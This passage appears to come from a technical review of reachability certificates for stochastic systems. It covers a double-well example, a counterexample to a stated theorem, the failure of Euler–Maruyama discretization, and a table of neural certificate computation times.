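Noise can also carry a system to a goal that the drift alone would never reach. *Almost Sure Reachability* in the title of Bahari Kordabad, Majumdar and Soudjani (2026), in *Almost Sure Reachability in Continuous-time Stochastic Systems*, means reaching the goal with probability one from every start. Their main example is

dx = (4x − 4x³) dt + σ dW, with σ² = 0.4.

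The drift pulls the state toward whichever of −1 and 1 is nearer, and the goal is a small interval around 1. A state near −1 reaches the goal only after a rare run of random pushes toward 1.

The proof uses two functions. The *drift function* V tends to infinity far away and doesn't increase on average outside a compact set, which prevents the state from escaping to infinity. The *variant* U is positive outside the goal and measures progress towards it. On each set V ≤ r, U is bounded above, and within a fixed time it falls by at least a fixed amount with at least a fixed positive probability. U may rise on average, since a positive chance of progress is enough.

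They claim that such a pair exists exactly when the system reaches an open, bounded goal with probability one. But the conditions as stated aren't sufficient. Let x follow dx = −x dt + dW, let y' = −y, and let the goal be the disc of radius 1 around (0, 5). If the system starts at (0, 0), y stays at zero, so the system never reaches the goal. Yet V = x² + y² decreases on average outside a small disc, and U = 1/(1 + x²) has a positive chance of falling at every state, because x can always move outward. Their proof relies on a process staying in some bounded set if it doesn't escape to infinity, but x eventually leaves every bounded set without escaping to infinity.

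This direction becomes true if we also require that V not increase on average anywhere outside the goal. By the calculation that gave 1 − V(x(0))/β, V then stays below r until arrival with probability at least 1 − V(x(0))/r. While V is below r, some fixed number M of successive drops in U would bring the process to the goal. The chance of M successive drops is at least some fixed positive number in each block of M periods, so the process eventually arrives if V stays below r. Since r can be arbitrarily large, the probability of arrival is one.

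(The proof of the converse has a gap too. It uses the probability of travelling far out before coming near the goal, and treats this as if it couldn't rise on average, although it can once the process has been near the goal and left again.)

In the example with two wells, the system does reach its goal with probability one. One drift function V that meets the stronger requirement is the absolute value of the integral of e^(5(s² − 1)²) from the edge of the goal to x, which gives 𝒜V = 0 outside the goal. But reaching the goal can still take a very long time. Kramers' formula, a standard estimate for such crossings, gives an average of roughly 160 time units for the trip from −1, and halving σ raises this to about half a billion.

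A discrete-time model of this system can give the wrong result. The usual scheme, Euler–Maruyama, replaces x by x + 4x(1 − x²)Δt plus a Gaussian noise term. Without the noise, each step at least doubles |x| once |x| exceeds √(1 + 3/(4Δt)), which is about 8.7 for Δt = 0.01. The noise can push the state that far, so the discrete model has a positive probability of diverging and never reaching the goal. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues therefore certify the continuous system directly.

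For systems that act in discrete steps, *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) gives a lower bound on P_k(x), the probability of reaching the goal safely from x within k steps. P_k(x) is 1 in the goal and 0 in the unsafe set. Elsewhere, it is the expected value of P_{k−1} at the next state. The certificate is a family of functions, one for each k, that satisfies this recursion as an inequality with small allowances for error. Subtracting the accumulated allowances from the kth function gives the lower bound on P_k.

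### Certified probabilities

Kong and colleagues trained the networks on verified bounds, as Li and colleagues did for the drone, but with 𝒜V in place of V̇, so a loss of zero is a proof. They required a 95% probability of reaching the goal safely, which means β = 20, and obtained it for every system in the table. *Geometric Brownian motion* is a process whose noise grows in proportion to the state.

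| System | State variables | Controller | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | given in advance | 7 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | none | 14 seconds |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | none | 71 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | none | 32 hours |
| Pendulum swing-up | 2 | trained with V | 5 minutes |
| Lorenz system | 3 | trained with V | 3.9 hours |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | trained with V | 23 hours |

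All simulated runs with the jointly trained controllers reached the goal safely, so the true probability may be far above 95%. Kong and colleagues ran the 2025 method of Neustroev and colleagues without its conditions for staying in the goal. It also certified 95% for the given pendulum controller, in about two minutes, and for geometric Brownian motion with two state variables, in 54 seconds, but it ran out of memory with three.

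For larger systems, Kong and colleagues check the conditions at random states and adjust only the last layer of V, which makes the search a linear program. With a million samples, this takes about a minute and a half for ten state variables and gives a value of 1 − 1/β above 0.9999. That value is not a certified probability, because the bound requires the conditions to hold everywhere in the domain. The samples show only, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, that they hold outside a set with at most 0.013% of the sampling probability. Under uniform sampling in ten dimensions, a box with 0.013% of the volume can span 41% of the domain along every axis.
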